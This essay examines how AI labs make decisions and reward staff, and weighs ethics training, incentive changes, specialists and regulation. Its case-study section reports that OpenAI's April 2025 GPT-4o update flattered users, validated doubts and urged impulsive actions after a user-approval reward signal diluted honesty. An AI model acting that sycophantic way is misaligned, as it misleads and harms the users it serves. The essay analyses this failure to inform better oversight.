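# Culture and incentives in AI labs: ethics training for developers and rewards for considering social impact

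## How AI labs make decisions and reward their staff

Ethics training for AI developers and rewards for considering social impact are two proposals for changing AI companies from the inside. AI developers make choices with wide social and economic consequences, yet most studied technical subjects and win recognition for technical results. Supporters want developers to learn some moral and political philosophy, employers and research institutions to reward work that benefits society, or both. Others think companies should hire specialists to handle ethical questions, or that governments should set rules and worry less about what developers believe.

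An AI lab is a company or company division, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops advanced AI models. Its developers are the researchers, engineers and product managers whose decisions shape a system. Ethics training is any teaching meant to improve moral judgement or conduct at work, from an online compliance module to a philosophy seminar. Responsible AI work is done inside a company to find and reduce harms from its AI systems.

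Moral philosophy is the study of what people ought to do and why. Engineers run into it when they have to decide whether a chatbot should encourage a user with a poor business plan, as the user asks, or give the answer that would serve the user better. Political philosophy is the study of power, justice and fair ways to govern people who disagree. It comes up when a model with hundreds of millions of users has to answer questions about abortion or immigration, because the lab must decide whose idea of a neutral answer to adopt and whether users should have a say in it. Developers settle these questions in practice whenever they decide which replies to reward, whether or not they consider the questions philosophical.

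### Who decides what

Research leads and executives first decide what a lab will work on next, for example making a model better at long programming tasks or less prone to error in medical advice, and divide the computing budget accordingly. Data teams then choose which websites, books, code and conversations the model learns from, and how heavily each counts. Their choices affect whose language and opinions the model reproduces, and whose work the lab uses without asking.

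Developers must also choose what to reward the model for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Staff take a base model, which has already learned from a large body of data, and train it further on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Whoever sets the signals' relative weights decides how much user approval matters compared with accuracy.

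At OpenAI in spring 2025, staff evaluated new models by running fixed sets of test questions, carrying out safety checks and having experienced colleagues talk with the model at length. They then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. So the people who design evaluations decide what counts as a failure, and someone also has to decide which failures can stop a release.

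Executives and product leads usually make the release decision after hearing from safety staff. Commercial pressure is most direct at this point, because a delay means lost sales and more time for rivals. Executives answer to a board, which labs set up in different ways. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

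The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as meaning that the founders will largely run the company and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. That would give ordinary staff some formal power, though Anthropic lets employees use their special class of shares to vote only on a limited set of matters. Such arrangements determine who can replace the chief executive but don't tell an engineer how to weight a reward signal, so many of the choices described above depend on the judgement of people well below the board.

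### What people still decide when AI writes the code

The division of labour in these jobs has changed quickly. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading engineers at both companies had stopped writing code themselves. Across Anthropic as a whole, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

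Brian Yang, an engineer at OpenAI, told a software conference that by November 2026 the company had built its ChatGPT advertising product with coding agents and no human-written code, as InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reported. Yang described engineers as managers of agents, and warned of sloppy code and of agents taking unsafe actions. According to the talk's abstract (QCon San Francisco, 2026), people remain responsible for the intent behind the work, the architecture, the constraints on the agents and the decision to release.

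Those are roughly the decisions with the largest social consequences, and each developer now makes them across more work. Anthropic calculates that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Supervision gets harder at that pace. One employee told the company about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

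Research is divided between people and AI in the same way. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but they may not choose the direction of research for long. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what to do next. Its best model as of April 2026 proposed a better step than the researcher's in 64% of them. The test favored the model, since Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly and had another copy of Claude do the judging. It also measured skill at reaching a research finding,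 not at judging whether the finding is worth having.

### What earns advancement

Labs publish little about how they judge their own staff, but the usual process at large technology companies is well known. Once or twice a year, a manager reviews each employee's work, mainly for its impact, meaning what the person shipped, how much the work improved a metric the company tracks, and how much colleagues relied on it. Managers then compare ratings. Promotions tend to go to people already working at the next level, and the ratings feed into bonuses and new share grants. A launch is convenient evidence in these reviews because it has a date, a list of contributors and usage figures. Researchers whose employers let them publish also build a reputation through conference papers, citations and benchmark results, and that reputation helps them move between labs.

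Anthropic is one example of a lab where responsibility grows with seniority. A new employee might fix a broken export button, while a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down under heavy load and designs the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A person may therefore spend years proving technical skill before getting much say over which problems to work on.

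Preventing harm is hard to credit in a review of this sort. A developer who talks colleagues out of a damaging feature has nothing to launch, and nobody can observe the damage that did not happen. When a goal is hard to measure, companies often use a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. Lines of code, for example, are a poor proxy for an engineer's productivity, and Anthropic says that it does not reward people for them. Yang favours performance work for coding agents because progress there is measurable, and the other measures in Yang's abstract are accepted output, speed, reliability and more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. The abstract shows which achievements are easy to measure, but it is not evidence that the advertising team ignored the effects on users, since a talk about engineering workflow would naturally focus on such measures.

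Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost at $107,000 per worker per month. Employ
equity involves larger sums. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the roughly 2.8 billion shares underlying staff options and stock units by the $83 offering price, which gave a gross average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. This average doesn't show how unevenly the awards are spread or subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options. By the same arithmetic, each $1 change in the share price changes the average by about $528,000.

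It is less clear how such holdings affect any particular decision. Almost no engineer can move the share price alone, and although a successful launch might raise it, a scandal would lower it. More plausibly, the holdings have the general effect of giving staff, as owners, a strong personal interest in the company's growth.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that the AI field concentrated on making systems more capable and paid little attention to their social impact. He divided the measures that could lead developers to choose beneficial designs into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures influence developers regardless of what they want, either through constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or through incentives, which make some designs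 more rewarding than others. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build socially beneficial AI. His examples of these include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing the message attractively and stigmatizing harmful work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) highlights another of Baum's suggestions, which is to get researchers to declare publicly that they care about safe AI and then remind them when they fall short. This relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs.

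The two kinds of measure interact, because an extrinsic measure can succeed or backfire depending on how the people subject to it react. Baum notes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed with hardly any enforcement because people accept them. But a ban on flag burning might lead to more burnt flags, since burning one would become a protest against the ban. According to the literature review, Baum holds that intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective, though in the abstract Baum more cautiously calls them "at least as important". The support for either claim is indirect, because there was little research on AI developers to draw on and Baum took most of the examples from fields such as environmental protection.

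Four positions on what to do about AI labs have emerged:

- Teach developers moral and political philosophy, so that they recognise the ethical questions in their work and reason about them better.
- Change what developers are rewarded for, so that considering social impact helps a career instead of slowing it.
- Employ specialists, such as the philosophers whom some labs already have on staff, and leave developers to do what they are good at.
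- Rely on outside rules, chiefly law, which bind a company whatever its culture.

Teaching is an intrinsic measure, while law, pay and promotion are extrinsic. But a company that promotes people for preventing harm also shows everyone else what it admires. Specialists who advise engineers may change what the engineers want, which is intrinsic, while reviewers who can stop a launch constrain them, which is extrinsic.

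### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI said it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day.

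The update included several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest reply scores higher. If the thumbs ratings are given a weight of 30%, the honest reply scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training would then reward flattery, though nobody decided that it should. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it offered the explanation as an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post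 on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's fixed evaluations showed no problems, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and the unease of a few testers, and it launched the model. A week later it wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not name any person or committee as having made the decision.

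Ethics training might have helped testers describe the problem more precisely. Staff already knew the principle, since the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and they had been discussing the risk for some time. But moral philosophy courses commonly cover the difference between pleasing people and doing them good. A tester who had that difference in mind might have reported that the model flattered users, which is harder to set aside than a remark about tone. The people who made the decision would still have had to give that report more weight than the A/B test.

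OpenAI disclosed nothing about how the launch team earned bonuses or promotions, so any claim that pay pushed the decision would be a guess. If OpenAI gives credit for launches and user approval, as the general pattern in the industry suggests, the team would have lost something by holding the update back and gained nothing visible. Credit for catching a fault before release would have weakened that incentive to launch. A bonus tied to user satisfaction would have strengthened it, because satisfaction was the measure that misled everyone.

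The case for specialists looks stronger here, although these specialists lacked authority. OpenAI already employed people who studied emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the release process, and the expert testers could voice doubts but had no power to stop a release. OpenAI moved towards giving such concerns more authority when it promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence, and to give hands-on testing more weight. None of the six process changes it announced involved teaching staff or altering their pay. That is only weak evidence that neither would have mattered, since a company explaining its own mistake has reason to prefer procedural causes to financial ones.

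A law could have required a sycophancy test before release, but only if legislators had thought of the problem before OpenAI's own release team built a test for it. Making OpenAI liable for harm to users would have required less foresight from legislators, because it would have left the company to work out what might go wrong. It would also have given OpenAI a financial reason to take the testers' unease seriously.

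## The case for teaching developers moral and political philosophy

OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's reward signals was a technical adjustment with moral consequences, and supporters of ethics training think AI development is full of such choices. Their argument has five steps:

- Design choices embody values, because they favour some people's interests over others'.
- Developers make many of these choices before anyone outside the team sees the system.
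- People without training in moral and political philosophy often miss the moral question in a design choice, or misdescribe it.
- Training makes them better at recognising such questions and reasoning about them.
- People who reason better about moral questions make better choices.

Few people dispute that design choices embody values. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, give the example of a system that detects disease, which will catch more cases if its developers accept more false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people are ill. A strict setting finds 7 of them and wrongly alarms 20 healthy people, while a looser one finds 9 and wrongly alarms 120. Whoever picks the looser setting has decided that finding two more patients is worth wrongly alarming 100 more healthy people. That may well be right, but it is a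 value judgment that developers can't derive from the data alone.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) goes further and calls every technical choice value-laden. This seems too strong, since a faster way to divide a calculation among chips rarely favours anyone's interests. The case for teaching developers philosophy only needs many of the consequential choices to be value-laden. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) finds opportunities for collective decisions throughout development, and notes that the choice of training objective can embed trade-offs between competing goals.

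Timing matters because early choices are hard to undo. According to the toolkit paper, studies of early-stage AI design consistently find that teams rarely discuss values openly while forming a concept, and that major changes become difficult or unlikely once the concept is settled. For example, if a companion chatbot's revenue depends on daily use, a reviewer who sees it a month before launch can ask for a warning message, but redesigning it to encourage lonely users to go out and meet people would require a different business model.

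The evidence that untrained people miss the moral question is more mixed. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) interviewed people who build human-like AI, and a majority of them, twelve, believed that their work would have no effect on how users or other researchers view communication among humans. But 57% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reported ethical concerns, and those from marginalised groups tended to report them more often. Being treated badly by a system may therefore teach people some of what supporters expect a course to teach. Many of these practitioners had probably never taken such a course, since an earlier survey across 20 countries, described in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), found that few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

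Philosophy is more likely to help when people misdescribe a problem. Many people, like OpenAI's testers, sense that something is wrong but can't say what. A common example is the engineer who treats every unfair result as a fault in the data and looks for a better dataset, when the data may accurately record an unfair society.

Short exercises can at least raise test scores. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) scored much higher on ethical awareness and reasoning after a group discussion than before it. Only studies of what people do after training can show whether better reasoning leads to better choices, though supporters often treat the link as obvious. Someone can argue well in a seminar and then do whatever it takes to meet a launch date, or use a new skill in argument to defend what they already wanted to do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026),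 a review of about five years of research, notes that practitioners who accept responsible AI values in principle do not always prioritize them in daily work.

### Harland, the philosopher-builders and the Pope

James Harland, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne, argued for teaching ethics in *Artificial intelligence researchers must learn ethics* (2017), published soon after more than 100 technology entrepreneurs and company founders wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. He accepted that the UN had a role but argued that responsibility also had to begin in the lab. He pointed out that researchers advance by specialising, so they may never study moral reasoning, yet someone must decide whether a driverless car should hit a cat or swerve and endanger its passengers.

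Most computing degrees already included a course on professional ethics, but Harland found that these courses usually dealt with intellectual property, copyright, patents and privacy. He suggested adding ways to determine the lesser of two evils, legal concepts such as criminal negligence, and the history of technology's effects on society. He also thought research proposals should have to explain how they account for ethics. These changes would help an engineer think about the cat, but they would help less with a question Harland quotes from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum: "The driverless car will have ethics; the question is whose?"

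The Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit, has a more ambitious plan. Brendan McCord, who founded and sold two AI companies before taking up philosophy, set it up to train what he calls philosopher-builders. It works with the Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford, part of the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. The Oxford institute's *Philosophy to code* describes a philosopher-builder as technically exceptional and able to think systematically about "the values that guide design".

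In *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), an interview with Caroline Green of the Oxford institute, McCord said that a technologist's first duty is to ask "what am I building for?" He thinks most technologists inherit their answer from the puzzle in front of them, a narrow reading of the market and the small circles they move in. He also expects philosophical founders to do well commercially, because a bold idea attracts talent and capital. That may be true, but training matters most when the better design earns less. McCord partly concedes this when he praises a former OpenAI research leader who came to the Oxford lab to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue, which he thought would be hard to justify under a company's business model.

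McCord and the philosopher Philipp Koralus, who directs the lab, teach an eight-week seminar that combines philosophical readings with visits from people who build AI. The syllabus, *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar* (Koralus and McCord, 2025), starts with truth-seeking AI and assigns John Stuart Mill on free discussion and part of Plato's *Theaetetus*. For the class on privacy, students read Benjamin Constant's comparison of ancient and modern liberty and met the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum and an engineer from Apple. For the class on collective intelligence, they read Friedrich Hayek and a paper on aligning recommender systems with human values, and met a visitor who led a team at the image-generation company Midjourney. In another week, two researchers who worked on the Habermas Machine came to discuss it. The system uses AI to help people who disagree find common ground.

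Koralus and McCord (2026), in *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar*, announced autonomy in the age of AI agents as the theme for 2026 and listed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the speakers. One reading, a chapter of Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, shows how an old text can bear on a design decision. Tocqueville feared a mild despotism that would keep citizens comfortable and spare them the trouble of thinking. A developer who has read it may wonder whether an agent that replies to messages on its user's behalf by default should ask the user first, even though asking is slower and users may like it less.

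The seminar ends with a clinic for people who want to build something. By October 2025 McCord's institute had backed 100 projects in a year, with grants of $2,000 to $10,000 each. But the seminar is mainly for graduate students in philosophy and computer science, so it reaches labs mostly through its speakers and the jobs its students later take. Cosmos Institute's *research and fellowships* page also lists collaborators at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft AI. Applicants have to explain why they are interested, which keeps the discussion good, but it also means the seminar's success would be weak evidence that a compulsory course would work for engineers who don't want to take it.

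Pope Leo XIV appealed to developers in paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Such an appeal makes sense only if developers have real choices to make. It also reaches people whom an Oxford seminar never will, although appealing to people's conscience is easier than teaching them a way of reasoning.

### What political philosophy adds to ethics

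Ethics courses for computing students usually cover bias, often by tracing its source. *Political Philosophy in the AI Ethics Classroom* argues that students can't tell whether a system is unfair without some political philosophy. It gives the example of an imaginary program that predicts who is good with computers. The program learns that older people are less likely to have this skill, which is accurate because an ageist society has given them fewer chances to learn. If a charity uses the program to allocate places on a free computing course, its mistakes may give extra places to older people and make up for some of the earlier unfairness. If an employer uses it to screen applicants, older people lose jobs because they lack skills they had little chance to acquire.

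Two ideas of equal opportunity distinguish the cases. Formal equality of opportunity requires that the same rules apply to everyone, and a program that doesn't use applicants' ages might satisfy it. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people had a fair chance to gain the qualifications, and the employer's program fails that test. But the paper allows that an employer working on a cure for a neglected disease might be justified in hiring people who already have the skills.

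The conflict is sharper in criminal justice, where some American judges use software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A 2016 investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. An invented example shows why better engineering alone cannot remove the difficulty. Take two groups of 100 defendants and a program that catches 80% of those who would reoffend in each group:

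| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 10 | 4 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless defendants wrongly rated high-risk | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, so a judge can read it the same way for everyone. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive one. The rate of false alarms among harmless people is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*, where *p* is the share of a group that would reoffend, *c* is the share of those people whom the program rates as high-risk, and *v* is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. Because *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too. Developers could equalise them by rating 12 more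 harmless people in group B as high-risk, but then only half of that group's high-risk ratings would be correct, and 12 more people might go to jail.

Moral philosophy can help a developer think about which error is worse. Political philosophy also covers who may make that choice for a whole jurisdiction and how, whether the choice should be public, and whether a defendant can challenge a rating. Those who might make the choice could include the software company, the judge, the legislature, or a body on which defendants and victims have a say. A developer who has only learned to weigh harms may set a threshold conscientiously without noticing that the company was not elected to set it.

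In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes this argument about self-driving cars. He objects to deducing a car's behaviour from one moral theory and to expecting social science to supply the whole answer, because people make these decisions together. He wants engineers to pay attention to reasonable disagreement, individual agency and legitimacy, meaning whether the decision-maker has the right to decide. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) adds that formal measures of fairness correspond to rival traditions in moral and political philosophy, so developers who choose one take a side whether or not they know it.

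### The objection from legitimacy

Political philosophy itself raises a difficulty for the proposal to teach it, because a course may improve an engineer's reasoning but gives the engineer no mandate to settle public questions. Doctors' training doesn't entitle them to set health policy, and an engineer trained in ethics is still a private employee whom the public can't elect or remove. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI systems, which may pursue good objectives that nobody had the right to impose. It cites social media as a warning, since useful platforms still provoked a backlash from people who did not accept their authority.

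The objection would be weaker if developers wanted roughly what everyone else wants. Jakesch and colleagues compared the priorities of three groups in the United States. They recruited 743 people to match the census, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 people who worked with AI, and excluded those who failed more than one attention check. Participants chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. When asked about particular systems, such as one that screens loan applications, they also rated most of the values as less important than the public did.

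The researchers calculate that politics explains about 27% of the gap on fairness, as 52% of the practitioner sample called themselves liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the census-matched one. The low numbers of women and Black respondents among the practitioners explain about 15% of their lower ratings overall.

The survey has serious limits. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large company, so they may not resemble the staff of an AI lab. The study also predates ChatGPT. All the groups tended to put privacy ahead of performance, and the public split almost evenly when fairness conflicted with performance. The practitioners' greater preference for fairness in that conflict was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for politics and other characteristics. Still, the later review of industry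 research reports that practitioners' priorities often differ from those of users and other groups, and lists this survey among its evidence. A philosophy course would not obviously close the gap, and might even widen it by giving practitioners better arguments for what they already preferred.

Teaching philosophy also means choosing a syllabus, and that choice can favour one political tradition. The readings for the 2025 Oxford seminar include Mill, Constant, Hayek, Michael Polanyi, Wilhelm von Humboldt and Tocqueville, all broadly in the classical liberal tradition, which is suspicious of central authority. The list omits Marx and John Rawls, one of the most influential political philosophers of the last century. McCord has said he likes Hayek and considers him underrated. Cosmos Institute's *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society* invites applications from people who want to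 expand autonomy and foster decentralisation, and names Liberty Fund, a foundation that promotes the study of liberty, among its partners. A student could come away thinking that a decentralised system is the thoughtful choice, while a social democrat might prefer one that a public body has the power to inspect and correct.

This doesn't make the seminar propaganda. Its students also read Habermas, whose political sympathies differ, and McCord says education should expose people to competing ideas of how to live. But any eight-week reading list omits most political thought, and one by socialists or effective altruists would be just as visibly slanted. The problem gets worse if an employer picks the readings, because a company has an interest in which theories of property, labour and regulation its engineers find persuasive.

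*Towards a more representative politics in the ethics of computer science* (Moore, 2020) proposes moving away from strict ethics curricula and including examples of political action, such as engaging with legislators. A developer's responsibility then includes what they do as a citizen, where they have the same standing as everybody else. This answers the complaint about mandates fairly well, but some students would find such a syllabus more partisan than reading Hayek.

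### Public reason and fair procedure

Rawls offers a reply that doesn't depend on engineers knowing better. He started from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism, that thoughtful people in a free society will keep disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life, however much they argue. His idea of public reason is that people who exercise political power over others should justify it with reasons those people could reasonably accept, whatever their faith or philosophy.

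If an engineer writes a chatbot's guidelines on abortion from a belief about when a soul enters the body, or from a conviction that religion is superstition, the guidelines rely on a doctrine that millions of users reject. People on all sides are more likely to accept a guideline to state the law accurately and present each side's arguments as its best defenders would. It won't satisfy everyone, since a person who believes that abortion is killing may not consider an even-handed summary neutral.

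In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to AI. He argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if developers found the true theory, they could not convince everyone else of it, and building it in anyway would impose it on people who disagree. Gabriel examines three ways of finding fair principles.

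One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who hold them for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights reduce suffering. Gabriel considers human rights the most promising basis for a global agreement, but warns that people agree more readily on rights against violence than on rights to food or health care. He is cautious about the apparent consensus in published AI ethics codes. A study of 84 such documents found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but their meanings varied between codes, and companies had written the largest share of the documents.

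Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would probably want some human control over it. They might also reject large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. To apply this to the risk-assessment program, a developer would have to imagine being a harmless defendant in group A, a harmless defendant in group B, or the victim of someone the program wrongly rated as safe. This makes it harder to overlook anyone, but two people can do the exercise honestly and still choose different thresholds.

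The remaining way is to ask people and combine their answers. Suppose a lab consults three equal groups of users on how its model should handle abortion. The first group ranks summarising both sides first, declining to answer second and giving an opinion third. The second ranks declining first, then giving an opinion, then summarising. The third ranks giving an opinion first, then summarising, then declining. Two-thirds of users prefer summarising to declining, two-thirds prefer declining to giving an opinion, and two-thirds prefer giving an opinion to summarising. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the winner depends on the order in which the lab holds the votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions in every case. Gabriel concludes that voting needs to be accompanied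 by public discussion, and values voting because it can make people's endorsement of the rules real instead of hypothetical.

A lab that only promises to ask its users has therefore left much undecided, and the people who design the consultation need to know what they are choosing. This makes the reply an argument for training too, though with a different aim from Harland's. Developers would learn to notice when a design decision is for other people to make, to explain it in terms those people could accept, and to recognise when a consultation is rigged or empty.

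In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) test the limits of this reply. They compare letting moral experts choose an AI system's values with letting the people it affects choose them. One argument for letting the public choose is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But real voters influence one another, and if each is more often wrong than right, a larger electorate does worse. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about morality that led people to propose a vote. Experts could also claim the same benefit by voting among themselves.

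Steingrüber and Baum think the stronger case for democracy is that it might prevent illegitimate coercion, though its defenders must first show that a model's behaviour coerces its users. They suspect that neither experts nor the public will be enough on their own. In one arrangement they describe, members of the public say which considerations matter and experts add any that are missing. Trained developers could contribute to this process without making the final decision.

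Fair procedure only partly answers the complaint about partisan syllabuses. A course could set Hayek beside Rawls and Marx and ask students to defend a view they dislike, which would make it less one-sided. But public reason is itself a liberal idea, and some religious believers object that it requires them to set aside their deepest reasons. The complaint about mandates is harder to meet. Himmelreich's concern with legitimacy applies even when everyone agrees with what a company has done, because agreeing with a decision is different from authorising someone to make it. Gabriel's work has since moved further towards procedure. In a January 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, he argued that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes, because the systems' operation has to be justified to the people they affect. An engineer can learn in a seminar why such a process is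 needed, but a company or a government has to set one up and abide by the result.

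## The case for changing what developers are rewarded for

Supporters of changing rewards accept that ethics training may help developers reason better about moral questions, but doubt that developers will keep acting on that reasoning if it means missing promotions. Where performance reviews give more credit for launches than for preventing harm, a developer who spends a month studying how a companion chatbot affects lonely users falls a month behind a colleague who spends that time shipping features. Over several years, the colleague is promoted and decides what the team builds next, so rewards affect who makes decisions as well as how each person makes them.

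In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI in their work or products. One worried that colleagues were shipping AI products nobody could audit, but also wanted a promotion, and said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In an accompanying survey of 303 people, audits and bias testing were more common where employers gave clear incentives, though these employers may also take responsible AI more seriously in other ways.

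### What labs could reward

Most proposals ask companies to do for social impact what they already do for launches:

- Count work on social impact in performance reviews and promotion criteria.
- Protect working time for it.
- Give product teams targets for social impact as well as for growth.
- Pay bonuses for meeting such targets, as Meta and Microsoft have done for some social goals.
- Give people credit for stopping or delaying a launch when they have good reason.

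Many of these ideas come from practitioners. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019 and asked what they would change. They wanted the key performance indicators used to judge product teams to include responsible AI. They also wanted performance evaluations to cover qualitative work, which engineering teams often lack the skills to do and tend to neglect. A few said their employers had begun to reward internal teaching and "risk-taking for the public good".

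The same interviews support the case for protected time. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Protected time would shift that burden from the employee to the company. But a developer who has one day a week for social impact would still compete for promotion with colleagues who spend all five on launches, so promotion criteria would probably need to change too.

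Team targets suit harm prevention because it often takes several people, and no one has to prove who deserves the credit. But they also dilute each person's reward. If ten people share a bonus equally, someone who does all the extra work receives a tenth of the bonus that work earned.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended a power to veto an AI system. They wanted people at many levels to have this power, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members, and they wanted a veto to be final. But an employee who would lose a bonus by using a veto may never do so. Giving employees credit for stopping a launch is meant to remove that obstacle.

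Rakova and colleagues recruited practitioners already involved in responsible AI, partly through one another's recommendations, so these interviews show what committed people wanted. They don't show that the changes would work. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) also urges company leaders to create suitable incentives and provide resources, but it doesn't test any particular incentive.

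### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, updated from a 1975 article) collects cases in which organisations reward behaviour they say they want to discourage. For example, society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities promote them almost entirely for research. Publications are easier to document than good teaching, and they impress other universities. AI researchers are in much the same position, since benchmark results help them move between labs.

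One of Kerr's cases resembles the GPT-4o update. An insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" OpenAI's thumbs ratings were similarly poor at detecting flattery, since a user who enjoys it has no reason to press thumbs-down.

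Kerr also lists common management follies. Companies hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. They hope staff will report bad news early but reward good news and agreement with the boss. Both kinds of reward would discourage a tester from raising a vague worry shortly before a launch.

Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple, "objective" measures, and notice visible work more than invisible work. Sometimes concern for fairness or morality leads an organisation to accept an inefficient reward system. And sometimes the organisation is hypocritical and is getting the behaviour it really wants. The remedy depends on the cause. A lab that rewards speed by accident can correct its promotion criteria once someone points out the problem, but a lab whose leaders prefer speed and only talk about caution will resist better criteria or ignore them.

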